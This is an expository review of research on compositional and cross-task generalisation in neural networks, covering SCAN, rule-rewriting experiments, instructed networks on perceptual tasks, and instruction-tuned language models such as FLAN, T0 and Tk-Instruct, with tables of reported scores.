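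The actions explain most of this gap. "Walk left" becomes LTURN WALK, so a network that has never seen "turn left" combined with anything has still produced LTURN in many sequences, whereas it has only produced JUMP alone. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) tested this by changing SCAN so that "jump" meant WALK, an action the network had used everywhere. A transformer trained on the changed version was almost perfect. The failure on the original task therefore reflects trouble producing an unfamiliar action in a new place, rather than a complete inability to combine words.

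Lake and Baroni also measured the similarity of the network's internal representations of the commands, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", while the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. Because the network did not represent "jump" as the same kind of word as "run", what it learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". Someone who knows what "twice" means shouldn't need any examples of combined "jump" commands, but the network improved gradually as more were added to the training set, from 38.3% accuracy with 8 to 88.4% with 32.

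Even when the networks succeeded, they did not seem to be following rules. One network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% of commands that needed more actions right, and 60.2% when the experimenters told it how many actions to produce.

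### What later methods achieved

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) largely solved the "jump" problem in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*. They pointed out that the training data also fit a wrong rule, that a command of more than one word never involves jumping. Their network gives each word two separate representations, one for which action it stands for and one for how it affects the order. For "jump twice after look", the order part picks out "look", "jump" and "jump" in turn, and the action part converts them to LOOK JUMP JUMP. Noise added during training keeps each part from storing information that belongs in the other. The network reached 98.8% accuracy on "jump", compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

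*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes another network that separates word order from word meaning. The network was almost perfect once its training set included two combined "jump" commands. In both cases the designers had built in part of the solution, since they knew that actions and order are separate in SCAN. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) later used the method of Li and colleagues as a test case for a general theory of when networks can recombine what they have learned.

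Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, divided training into short episodes, each with some example commands, their actions, and a new command to carry out. The meanings of the words changed between episodes, so "jump" might stand for a different action in each one. The network therefore had to work out what "jump" meant from the episode's examples, rather than store a fixed meaning in its weights, and combine that meaning with the rest of the command. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer trained in the ordinary way.

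This is in-context learning, and here it succeeded where ordinary training had failed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports the same contrast. Its networks recombine familiar parts when they learn a task in context, but not when they learn it by changing their weights.

None of these methods solved all of SCAN. The 2023 network got all the longer commands wrong. The "jump" test only requires putting a new word into a familiar slot. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that most models with near-perfect scores on that test score below 10% when the same commands are split differently into training and test sets, so that a network must apply "twice" to a whole phrase such as "jump around left" for the first time. As Lake and Baroni concluded in 2023, this kind of practice helps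 when the new problem resembles the practice episodes but does not extend to kinds of combination that the episodes never included.

### People on a matching task

*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) tested the claim that people find such combinations easy, which had mostly rested on thought experiments. The study replaced the English words with invented ones and the actions with coloured circles. "Dax" might stand for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. To answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a participant first works out "wif blicket dax", which is green, red, green. "Kiki" then moves the blue of "lug" to the front, giving blue, green, red, green.

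Participants studied 14 phrases with their colours and then answered 10 new ones. One word, "zup", appeared only by itself during study but in combination during the test, like "jump" in SCAN. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026), the most recent account of the data, gives the number of participants as 23 and reports that 80.7% of their answers followed the rules on average. Participants got 72.5% right when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 phrases never got more than 2.5% of the new ones right.

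These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or did not master the study phrases. In the part of the test that covered one function at a time, the average was 84.3% with these exclusions and 72.0% without them. The mistakes also followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one circle for each word, as though "fep" were the name of another colour. In nearly a quarter of the mistakes that involved "kiki", people kept the colours in the order of the words.

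The comparison with recurrent networks was uneven, because the participants already spoke a language with words like "thrice" and "between", while the networks had no prior training. Training on many invented grammars removes much of the difference. The 2023 study by Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, each with its own grammar, none of them the one used with people. The network from the best training run answered all the test phrases correctly when it gave its most likely answer. Its training had also included human-like mistakes, and when the researchers sampled its answers at random, 82.4% followed the rules, close to the human figure.

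In this task, the learner picks up a language from examples and is then given instructions in it. The task shows that a learner can follow new instructions in a language it has just learned, which SCAN does not test because its vocabulary is fixed.

### How many rules a network has to practise

SCAN has no separate input, so researchers cannot use it to study how a network learns to apply an instruction to different inputs. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) separated the instruction from the input. The instruction is a rule *x* → *y*, which means "find the first *x* in the string and replace it with *y*", and the input is a string *z*.

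Given the rule aa → bac and the string caaba, the network has to find aa, split the string into c, aa and ba, and replace aa with bac, which gives cbacba. If the pattern occurs more than once, only the first occurrence changes, so iss → art turns mississippi into martissippi. A string without the pattern, such as canada, stays the same. Although each operation is very simple, a list of such rules, called a Markov algorithm, can carry out any computation when the rules are applied in order and repeatedly.

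Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch on strings of lowercase letters. They fixed the training set at one million examples and varied how many rules it contained. With 200 rules, each rule had 5,000 training strings, and with 10,000 rules, each had 100. They tested each network on 100,000 examples with rules that had not appeared in training.

Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never applied new rules successfully, no matter how many examples of each training rule they saw. Networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a few examples per rule. Accuracy rose steeply at around 400 rules. The report gives the threshold as 400 in some places and 500 in others, so the exact number matters less than the steep rise.

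In a second experiment, some strings did not contain the pattern, so the network had to decide whether the rule applied. Networks trained on too few rules copied every string unchanged. Copying is a good policy for a network that has learned little else. In a set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules, where 10% of the examples call for no change, there are about eleven times as many unchanged strings as examples of any single rule. Networks trained on more than about 400 rules applied new rules correctly, and varying the share of unchanged strings from 10% to 50% made little difference.

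The threshold also depends on how varied the strings are. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on strings that contained the pattern a set number of times and tested them on strings that contained it from 1 to 20 times. The table gives the accuracy on new rules.

| Occurrences of the pattern in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
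| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 500 rules, networks trained on a mixture of different kinds of string succeeded more than half the time, while networks trained on only one kind almost always failed. No mixture made up for having only 200 rules.

### Why more examples of the same rule do not help

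A network can fit examples of iss → art in two ways. It can store the rule and write "art" whenever it is given "iss", or it can learn a general procedure that finds whatever *x* it is given and copies out whatever *y* it is given. Both produce the same output on every example of iss → art, so more of these examples cannot distinguish them. Examples of a different rule can, because having stored iss → art does not help with them. A network that stores rules one by one uses more of its capacity for each added rule, while the general procedure stays the same size.

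This explanation is likely but unproven. The first version of *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) said that its results were empirical and still lacked a theoretical justification. Related experiments support the explanation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that small transformers trained on few tasks predict as if they had memorised them, and switch to a general solution as the number of tasks grows. This happened with several kinds of task, including linear regression.

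*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds in networks that learn to continue random sequences. A network above the lower threshold finds a general solution at some point in training, but only a network above the higher one keeps it indefinitely. So a network that can perform new tasks halfway through training may lose that ability by the end. These studies specify the task with examples or sequences in the prompt, so they support the explanation only by analogy.

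The result also makes sense if one counts tasks instead of examples, since a million examples of 200 rules are still only 200 tasks.

Uneven training sets reduced accuracy on new rules only when the number of rules was close to the threshold. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once a few rules accounted for most of the examples, but with 10,000 or more it hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network learns very little from a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples, so an uneven set of 1,000 rules works like an even set of fewer than 500. This explanation must be incomplete, since 0.1% of a million is still 1,000 examples, and in other runs a handful per rule was enough. Perhaps the network learns little from rules that are rare compared with the others because the common rules dominate training.

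### The range of the rules

Training on many similar rules is not enough for a network to follow different kinds of rules. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on rules whose strings all followed a pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated groups (abcabc) or mirrored groups (abccbaabc). A network trained on one of these families could apply new rules from the same family, but its accuracy was zero on rules with a looser version of the pattern. Training on repeated letters and repeated groups together did not help. Networks trained on all three families applied looser patterns and unrestricted rules with high accuracy after training on 5,000 rules, but with zero accuracy after 500.

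*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds a similar effect with linear tasks, which it represents as directions on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from near the other. Networks succeeded on the test tasks only when the cap extended to about 120 degrees, roughly regardless of the tasks' dimension. The variety of tasks in a training set therefore depends on at least their number and how much of the space they cover.

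One could object to calling any of this task-level generalisation, because find-and-replace can be described as a single task whose input has three parts, *x*, *y* and *z*. In that case, the network learned one task from a million examples, and a new rule is just a new input. The mathematics of training fits both descriptions equally well. The experiment shows that a network learns to use the part of its input that states the rule only if that part varies enough during training, which should hold under either description. But it provides little evidence about instructions that call for different operations, since every rule here calls for the same one.

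A later version of the study, *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), used more varied rules. Each was an algebraic identity such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*), and the model had to find a matching part of a long expression and rewrite it. For (2*x* + 5)² − (3*y* − 6)², it had to recognise that *a* is 2*x* + 5 and *b* is 3*y* − 6. With the training set fixed at 50,000 examples, training on more identities again improved performance on new ones. This model was pretrained, though, and nobody knows which identities were in its pretraining data. The researchers chose the task because the model did poorly on it without further training.

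### A follow-up with code

To test whether the result also holds for practical models, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models to write programs from descriptions. The baseline training set had 20,000 coding examples. They then replaced some of these with general instructions from Alpaca, a dataset covering many subjects, keeping the total at 20,000. The table gives average scores on four coding tests.

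| Coding examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models wrote better programs after training on fewer coding examples, and both did best with 2,000 general examples. Adding reasoning problems as a third collection raised CodeQwen's best score slightly, to 68.5. With a larger set of 75,000 examples, swapping 1,000 of them for general instructions raised the average from 66.4 to 68.1, but one of the mixtures with reasoning problems lowered it to 65.9.

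This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiments. The gains here are two or three points, whereas those experiments went from no success to nearly complete success. DeepSeek-Coder's gain came mostly from one test, HumanEval, where its score rose from 62.2 to 68.3. Its score on another, MBPP, fell from 75.7 to 75.4. The results suggest that some variety helps a specialised model understand what a description asks for, but they don't show a threshold. They also can't show transfer to an unfamiliar kind of task, because the models were tested on writing programs, which made up most of their training. Work on large instruction-tuning sets tests such transfer more directly.

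### Instructions for simple perceptual tasks

The instructions in the rewriting experiments were rules written in letters. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, used English sentences as instructions for tasks that don't involve text. They used 50 simple tasks of the kind psychologists use to study perception and decisions. In each task, the network receives one or more stimuli through either of two sensory channels. Each stimulus has a direction and a strength. The network usually has to wait for a signal and then either respond in some direction or not respond.

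In one task, DM (decision-making), two stimuli appear and the network must respond in the direction of the stronger one. In AntiDM, it must choose the weaker one. In other versions, it must attend only to the first channel or only to the second. In COMP1, two stimuli appear one after the other, and the network must respond to the first if it was stronger and otherwise not respond.

A pretrained language model converts each instruction to a list of numbers, and a trained linear layer compresses the list to 64 numbers. A recurrent network with 256 units receives these along with the stimuli, and they stay constant throughout the trial. Riveland and Pouget froze the language model's weights, so training changed only the linear layer and the recurrent network. They wrote 20 instructions for each task and used 15 of them for training. With the best language models, the networks were 94% to 97%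 correct on practised tasks when given the other five wordings.

The networks were trained on 45 tasks and tested on the other five, and this was repeated with different sets until every task had been held out. The table shows how well the networks did on their first attempt at a held-out task, before any feedback. The networks differ only in how they were told which task to perform.

| Information about the task | Size of the language model | First-attempt score |
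|---|---|---|
| Task structure coded by hand | none | 88% |
| Instruction read by SBERT (large) | 300 million parameters | 83% |
| Instruction read by SBERT | 100 million | 79% |
| Instruction read by GPT-2 (XL) | 1.5 billion | 68% |
| Instruction read by CLIP | 60 million | 68% |
| Instruction read by BERT | 100 million | about 66% |
| Words in the instruction, without their order | none | 64% |
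| Instruction read by GPT-2 | 100 million | 57% |
| Arbitrary label for each task | none | 39% |

An arbitrary label gives the network no information about a new task, so its 39% comes from behaviour that all the tasks share, such as not responding too early. The hand-coded network gets a description built from ten features, including whether to choose the stronger or the weaker stimulus. Its score shows roughly how well a network can do with perfect information about how the new task relates to the old ones. The best instructed network came within five points of that score, and it reached 86% when Riveland and Pouget also trained the last layers of its language model.

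Given only a list of the words in each instruction, the network scored 64%, so much of the benefit comes from vocabulary alone. A word like "weaker" or "stronger" is already a strong clue to what to do. The remaining benefit depended more on how the language model had been trained than on its size. SBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, did much better than a GPT-2 model five times its size that had only learned to predict the next word. These language models are small and old by current standards, and the result doesn't show how well later models that predict text would do.

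### Controls and harder tests

A network might score well on a held-out task by recognising the task from the stimuli, without using the instruction. To test for this, Riveland and Pouget gave networks the stimuli for one held-out task and the instruction for another. The best networks lost the most accuracy, as expected if they had been relying on the instructions.

They also tried holding out four to six tasks from the same family, instead of five from anywhere in the set, so that the networks had fewer similar tasks to practise on. The two SBERT networks then scored 71% and 72%. The hand-coded network also fell, to 72%, which suggests that the scores dropped mainly because the networks had less relevant practice, and that the instructions were still effective.

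Thirty of the 50 tasks, including COMP1, need an instruction with an "if", and the instructed networks did worse on these than on tasks with a plain command. The tasks themselves were partly responsible, since the hand-coded network, which reads no sentences, was also less accurate on them. But accuracy fell significantly more for most of the instructed networks, so part of the difficulty was in extracting the condition from the sentence.

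### How an instruction selects a practised skill

Riveland and Pouget explain these results by a geometry that the instructions and the skills have in common. Consider four tasks that combine two choices: stronger or weaker stimulus, and first or second channel. In a network that generalises well, the change in activity between "stronger" and "weaker" points in the same direction whichever channel is involved. The four tasks then lie at the corners of a parallelogram. If "weaker, first channel" is the held-out task, its position follows from the other three:

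weaker-first = weaker-second − stronger-second + stronger-first.

The vectors for the instructions also form a parallelogram, because the sentences differ in the same two respects. The vector for a new instruction falls at the fourth corner, and the recurrent network maps it to the fourth corner in its own activity, which already produces the right behaviour. On this task, the large SBERT network scored 82% and the hand-coded one 92%. The network with GPT-2 (XL) had no consistent direction for "stronger" and "weaker", and scored 6%, below the 22% of the network with arbitrary labels.

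They measured this across all tasks by training a simple classifier to tell "stronger" from "weaker" in the second channel and then testing it on the first. If the classifier still works there, the two channels share a direction. Networks whose classifiers transferred better also did better on held-out tasks, with a correlation of 0.61. Giving a network the wrong instruction sharply reduced the transfer. In the SBERT models, the shared directions were already emerging in the middle layers before any training on the tasks, while in the other models they mostly appeared only in the final, trained layer.

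The same effect appears in single units. One unit responded most to one direction when the task was to respond toward the stimulus, and to the opposite direction when the task was to respond away from it, even though the network had never practised the second task. *Cognitive Control* describes a similar result in people's brains. Classifiers that learned to identify the parts of familiar tasks from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex also worked when people performed new combinations of those parts. This agrees with the proposed mechanism but does not test the role of language in it. Researchers have also found vectors that represent whole tasks, called function vectors, in pretrained language models.

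### Describing a task to another network

Riveland and Pouget also trained an additional network to do the reverse, producing an instruction from the recurrent network's activity. They then withheld the instruction for a task and let the system learn the right behaviour through feedback. In this phase, all the weights stayed fixed, and only the 64 numbers that normally carry the instruction could change. Once performance was good enough, the additional network generated a description of the task, which the researchers gave to a second, separately trained system.

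Using the describing network's descriptions, a partner that had practised all the tasks got 93% correct, and a partner got 78% on tasks it had never practised. More than half of the descriptions were sentences that had not occurred in training. When neither the recurrent network nor the describing network had trained on the task, partners still got 71% correct if they had practised it and 63% if they had not.

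Handing over the 64 numbers directly worked much worse, at 31% for a partner that had practised all the tasks. The two systems had the same design, but each had learned its own internal code, so neither could make much use of the other's numbers. The sentences worked because both had learned to read them. This illustrates, on a small scale, one advantage of instructions over examples. A learner that has worked out a task by trial and error can pass on the result in a sentence, and the next learner needs no feedback.

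### Where the certainty ends

Riveland and Pouget know exactly which tasks their networks practised and what the held-out tasks consist of. Ten features describe all 50 tasks, and a held-out task usually combines feature values that the network has practised in other tasks. The results therefore show compositional generalisation. The networks scored lower when a whole group of related tasks was left out of training, which suggests that this generalisation would not extend to a skill the network has never used.

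The language is not learned from scratch either. Riveland and Pouget tried two networks that had to learn to interpret whole instructions from the 50 tasks alone, and both did poorly compared with those that used a pretrained language model. Although the instructions contain only 181 different words, training on 45 tasks gives a network few chances to learn how their meanings relate. The language models had already learned this from ordinary text. So even when the recurrent network had never performed the held-out task, the model that processed its instructions had already been trained on many sentences containing words such as "weaker" and "opposite".

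## Tests of pretrained language models on tasks held out of training

Researchers can control which tasks a pretrained model is fine-tuned on, but not which ones appeared in the web text used for pretraining. The experiments below hold tasks out of fine-tuning only. In 2020, pretrained models failed almost every such test. By 2022 they passed many, mostly because researchers had started to fine-tune them on large numbers of other tasks with instructions.

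### GPT-2 and the Turking Test

In the Turking Test, Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on instructions, the guidelines that crowdworkers had followed to create three well-known datasets. The test is named after "turkers", people who do small paid jobs from written instructions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Efrat and Levy also gave the model some much easier tasks.

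| Task | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Write the *n*th word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the *n*th letter of a sentence | 1.3% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as being plural | 3.5% |
| Write questions about the highlights of a news story (NewsQA) | 4.2% |
| Write a true, a possible and a false caption for a photo (SNLI) | 0.4% |
| Write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph (SQuAD) | 0.2% |

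Always answering "the" would have scored 6.4% on the first task, and always answering "e" would have scored 13.8% on the second. The grading was also generous. Annotators accepted any output that began correctly, even if nonsense followed, and Efrat and Levy reported the better result from two text-generation methods for each task. On the three crowdworkers' tasks, they also counted outputs with the right form but the wrong content, and found only 6% to 22%.

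GPT-2 often continued the prompt instead of following it. Given the highlights of a story about an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver, it wrote more highlights. Given some of the photo captions, it wrote more instructions. For a paragraph about gold and silver objects, it wrote the question "Is the passage interesting/rich/interesting?", and 23% of its outputs on that question-writing task contained only questions that would fit any paragraph. When asked for the *n*th word of a sentence, it repeated the sentence or the instruction 46% of the time.

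These mistakes are natural for a model trained only to predict how a text continues, since a list of highlights is likely to continue with another highlight. The scores therefore show that GPT-2 did not treat the instructions as directions to follow, but they are weaker evidence of whether it had the skills the tasks required. Efrat and Levy thought that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but that language models might also need some experience beyond text. Experiments over the next two years favoured training on instructions.

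### Training on some descriptions and testing on others

Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Task Descriptions*, fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 538 tasks and tested it on 599 new ones. Their dataset, ZEST, has 1,251 tasks, phrased as questions about US presidents, dog breeds or national parks. "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" counts as a task because it applies to any park. The model has to answer each question for about twenty passages, replying "NA" when a passage doesn't settle it.

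A task counted as solved only if the model's F1 score on its passages reached 90%. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. T5 solved 12% of the tasks. One of the researchers answered 55 of the tasks by hand and solved 42% of those. This strict standard understates the model's ability, because a model that is mostly right on every task can still solve none. T5's average F1 was 56%, and the researcher's was 74%.

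Some test questions came in pairs that differed by a word or so, for example with "waterfall" in one and "canyon" in the other, and the model got credit only if it solved both. It earned credit on 5% of the pairs and solved 22% of ordinary questions. Requiring both answers explains part of this drop, since a model with a 22% chance on each of two unrelated questions would solve both about 5% of the time. But average F1 also fell, from 63 on ordinary questions to 47 on paired ones, so the paired questions were harder individually.

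In two-thirds of the 100 errors that Weller and colleagues examined, T5 either answered when it should have written "NA" or wrote "NA" when it should have answered. Many of these errors seem to come more from misreading the passage than from misunderstanding the task. T5 scored low in 2020 even though the test required a fairly easy kind of generalisation, since the test tasks were close to the training tasks and had the same three subjects and question format.

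### How a held-out-task experiment works

Later experiments applied the same idea to many kinds of task at once. In one such experiment, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) collected 62 existing labelled datasets for their model FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, which turn an item into an instruction with an input and a correct output. Natural language inference datasets, for example, contain pairs of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second. A template for these might ask, "Does the first sentence imply the second?"

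Next, they sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as inference, translation and sentiment. To test inference, they removed every inference dataset, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on the remaining clusters, and gave it the inference instructions with no demonstrations. They repeated this for each cluster they tested, starting again from the pretrained model each time. To measure the effect of instruction tuning, they compared the results with the scores of the same pretrained model without it.

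The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers group datasets by task. If they hold out one inference dataset but train on others, the model has already practised inference and only the sentences are new. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster. When testing inference, they also removed paraphrase detection from training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to deciding whether one implies the other. They acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective.

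### Results from the first large collections

Mishra and colleagues took their instructions from the guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers on nine datasets. They divided these guidelines into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question, answering it or writing a plausible wrong answer. They fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an output shares with a reference answer in the same order.

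BART scored 32 with instructions and 13 without them. The score without instructions is a weak baseline, because the model has to guess what to do with the input. Scores rose most on classification tasks, from 0 to 52, presumably because a model that hasn't been told the possible labels is unlikely to produce the right one. On verification tasks, the score was 7 with or without instructions.

The 12 test tasks were two from each of six categories, and training included other tasks from the same categories. When Mishra and colleagues instead held out all the question-writing tasks, BART scored 17 on them with instructions and 6 without. It had scored 46 on the two question-writing tasks in the first split, where training included the other question-writing tasks. The two test sets are not identical, but the gap in scores suggests that much of the transfer came from training on similar tasks.

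BART also scored higher than GPT-3, 32 to 24, when the prompt included examples of wrong answers. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored higher, 44 to 35. GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger than BART but was not fine-tuned on these tasks.

FLAN's test tasks differed more from its training tasks, because the model never trained on any task from the cluster of similar tasks being tested. It still beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets when Wei and colleagues used the prompt template that had worked best on a separate set of examples.

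Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to produce T0. They held out four kinds of task at once: inference, choosing the best ending for a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets for these tasks, though it was about one-sixteenth the size. They left paraphrase detection in the training set, so T0's inference test was somewhat easier than FLAN's. T0 also beat a large language model without instruction tuning on 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual problems such as logic puzzles.

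*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger collection, built with the help of 88 contributors. It has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages. Wang and colleagues reserved 12 types for testing, which gave 119 English test tasks. They removed from training every task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. The test tasks were new in both type and source; no single split used by Mishra and colleagues had ensured both. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the training tasks and named the result Tk-Instruct.

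Wang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on people's preferences between outputs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired labellers wrote some of the training prompts, and users had sent the others to earlier versions of the model. Most were instructions such as "Write a story about a wise frog", while others gave a few examples or the start of a story. These prompts are a better sample of what people ask for than academic datasets are. But nobody had held a group of tasks out of the training data, and Wang and colleagues could not check whether the data overlapped with their test because the data were private.

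| Model on the 119 English test tasks | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a demonstration | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 fine-tuned on labels for the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's outputs at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time. Its prompts contained both a definition of the task and two demonstrations, so these scores reflect the combination. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 54.3 with both, and 45.0 when Wang and colleagues trained and tested it with only the definition.

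T0's score is the most surprising in the table, because the model had generalised to new kinds of task in its own collection but barely improved on T5 here. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions were too different from the prompts T0 had trained on. If so, a held-out test within one collection overstates how well a model follows instructions in general, because the training and test tasks share a style. Tk-Instruct, unlike T0, had the advantage of a familiar style on this test.

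### The number and variety of tasks

All these studies found that training on more tasks improved performance on new ones. Wei and colleagues added task clusters to the training set one at a time, up to seven, and the average score on three held-out clusters rose each time except when they added sentiment analysis. With the set of clusters fixed, using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised scores by almost ten points.

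Wang and colleagues trained models on many more tasks, up to 757. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling raised it by a similar amount. Performance levelled off at 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could also substitute for using a larger model. T5-large, which has less than 1 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost as high as the 48.4 that a model with 3 billion scored after training on 128.

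The small networks of Zhang and colleagues also needed more rules rather than more examples per rule, but they went abruptly from failure to success at a few hundred rules, whereas pretrained models improve gradually as training tasks are added. One likely reason is that pretrained models have already learned what the words in an instruction mean, so even a few training tasks can help.

In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, training BART on more tasks improved its performance on new tasks only when the model received instructions. The input therefore has to identify the task, and general practice at producing answers does not explain the improvement.

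### When instruction tuning made small models worse

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with five sizes of model. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest models, which had 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Every size improved on the tasks it had trained on. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's entire capacity, while a large one had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

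This can't be a fixed limit on size, because Webson and colleagues found that the same kind of training improved a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters. As possible explanations, they point out that T5 had learned to fill in missing words before it learned to continue text, which may be better preparation, and that their prompts varied more in length and style. One prompt is written as a request from an administrator of the question site Quora, who describes two posts and wants to know whether they can be merged. Wang and colleagues also saw steady gains with size, from the smallest T5 up to 11 billion parameters, and their tuned 3-billion-parameter model easily beat the untuned 11-billion-parameter one.

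None of these experiments varied the pretraining method and the prompts separately, so the cause of the disagreement is still unknown. The capacity explanation seems incomplete, because if it were the full explanation, small T5 models should have had the same trouble.

### The wording of the instruction

A model that understands a task should perform it about equally well with any clear wording, but GPT-3's accuracy depended on the wording. Webson and colleagues gave it ten wordings of RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers. GPT-3 got 58.8% right with the wording its makers had used, and a median of 53%, close to guessing, with the other nine. FLAN was also sensitive to wording on some datasets. On CB, another inference dataset, it averaged 64.1 over ten templates and scored 83.9 with the template chosen on separate items, though CB has only 56 test items.

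Varied wording in training may reduce this sensitivity. Webson and colleagues found that training with one prompt per dataset was enough to improve performance on new tasks. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts increased the median score on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between wordings on 7. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking for a question that would fit a given answer, helped further. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no benefit from using ten templates instead of one. Webson and colleagues think their prompts helped more because they were more diverse.

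Models sometimes scored higher without an instruction. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the best ending for a passage, which is very close to what it does in pretraining. T0's median score on it was 34% with instructions and 58% without. FLAN outperformed its pretrained model on only three of seven tasks of this kind. An instruction doesn't help when the input already shows the model what to do, and it may even make the model perform worse.

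In *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT expand each Super-NaturalInstructions definition into a short step-by-step procedure, then trained Tk-Instruct further with these procedures added to the instructions. Scores rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points, depending on model size. Adding the procedures only at test time raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points, so most of the benefit required training with them.

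These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. When Wu and colleagues reran the published code for the largest Tk-Instruct, it scored 60.0 instead of the published 62.0, and their improved version reached 60.9. The consistent gain across four model sizes is better evidence than any single score, but it is still modest given that ChatGPT had already worked out for the model how to do each task.

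### Comparison with models trained on the task's own labels

Models trained on labelled examples of the test task usually scored higher than models that relied on instructions. The fairest comparisons use the same pretrained model for both methods. On the English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, T5 scored 62.0 after instruction tuning on other tasks and 74.3 after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled items from each test task. On the 35 tasks in other languages, the corresponding scores for a multilingual T5 were 66.1 and 94.0. In Natural Instructions, separate BART models, each trained on one task's labels, averaged 66, compared with 32 for the model that had only instructions.

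The gap between FLAN and the supervised models depends a lot on the task. The table gives FLAN's average over all templates. The supervised models were T5 or BERT, both much smaller than FLAN.

| Dataset | Task | Before instruction tuning | FLAN | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge whether a film review is positive | 76.9 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | 79.5 | 92.2 | 89.2 |
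| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | 21.9 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Inference, with deliberately tricky items | 39.3 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 81.0 | 80.2 | 91.2 |
| MNLI | Inference | 35.7 | 51.1 | 92.2 |
| DROP | Answer questions that involve calculation | 3.8 | 21.9 | 80.5 |

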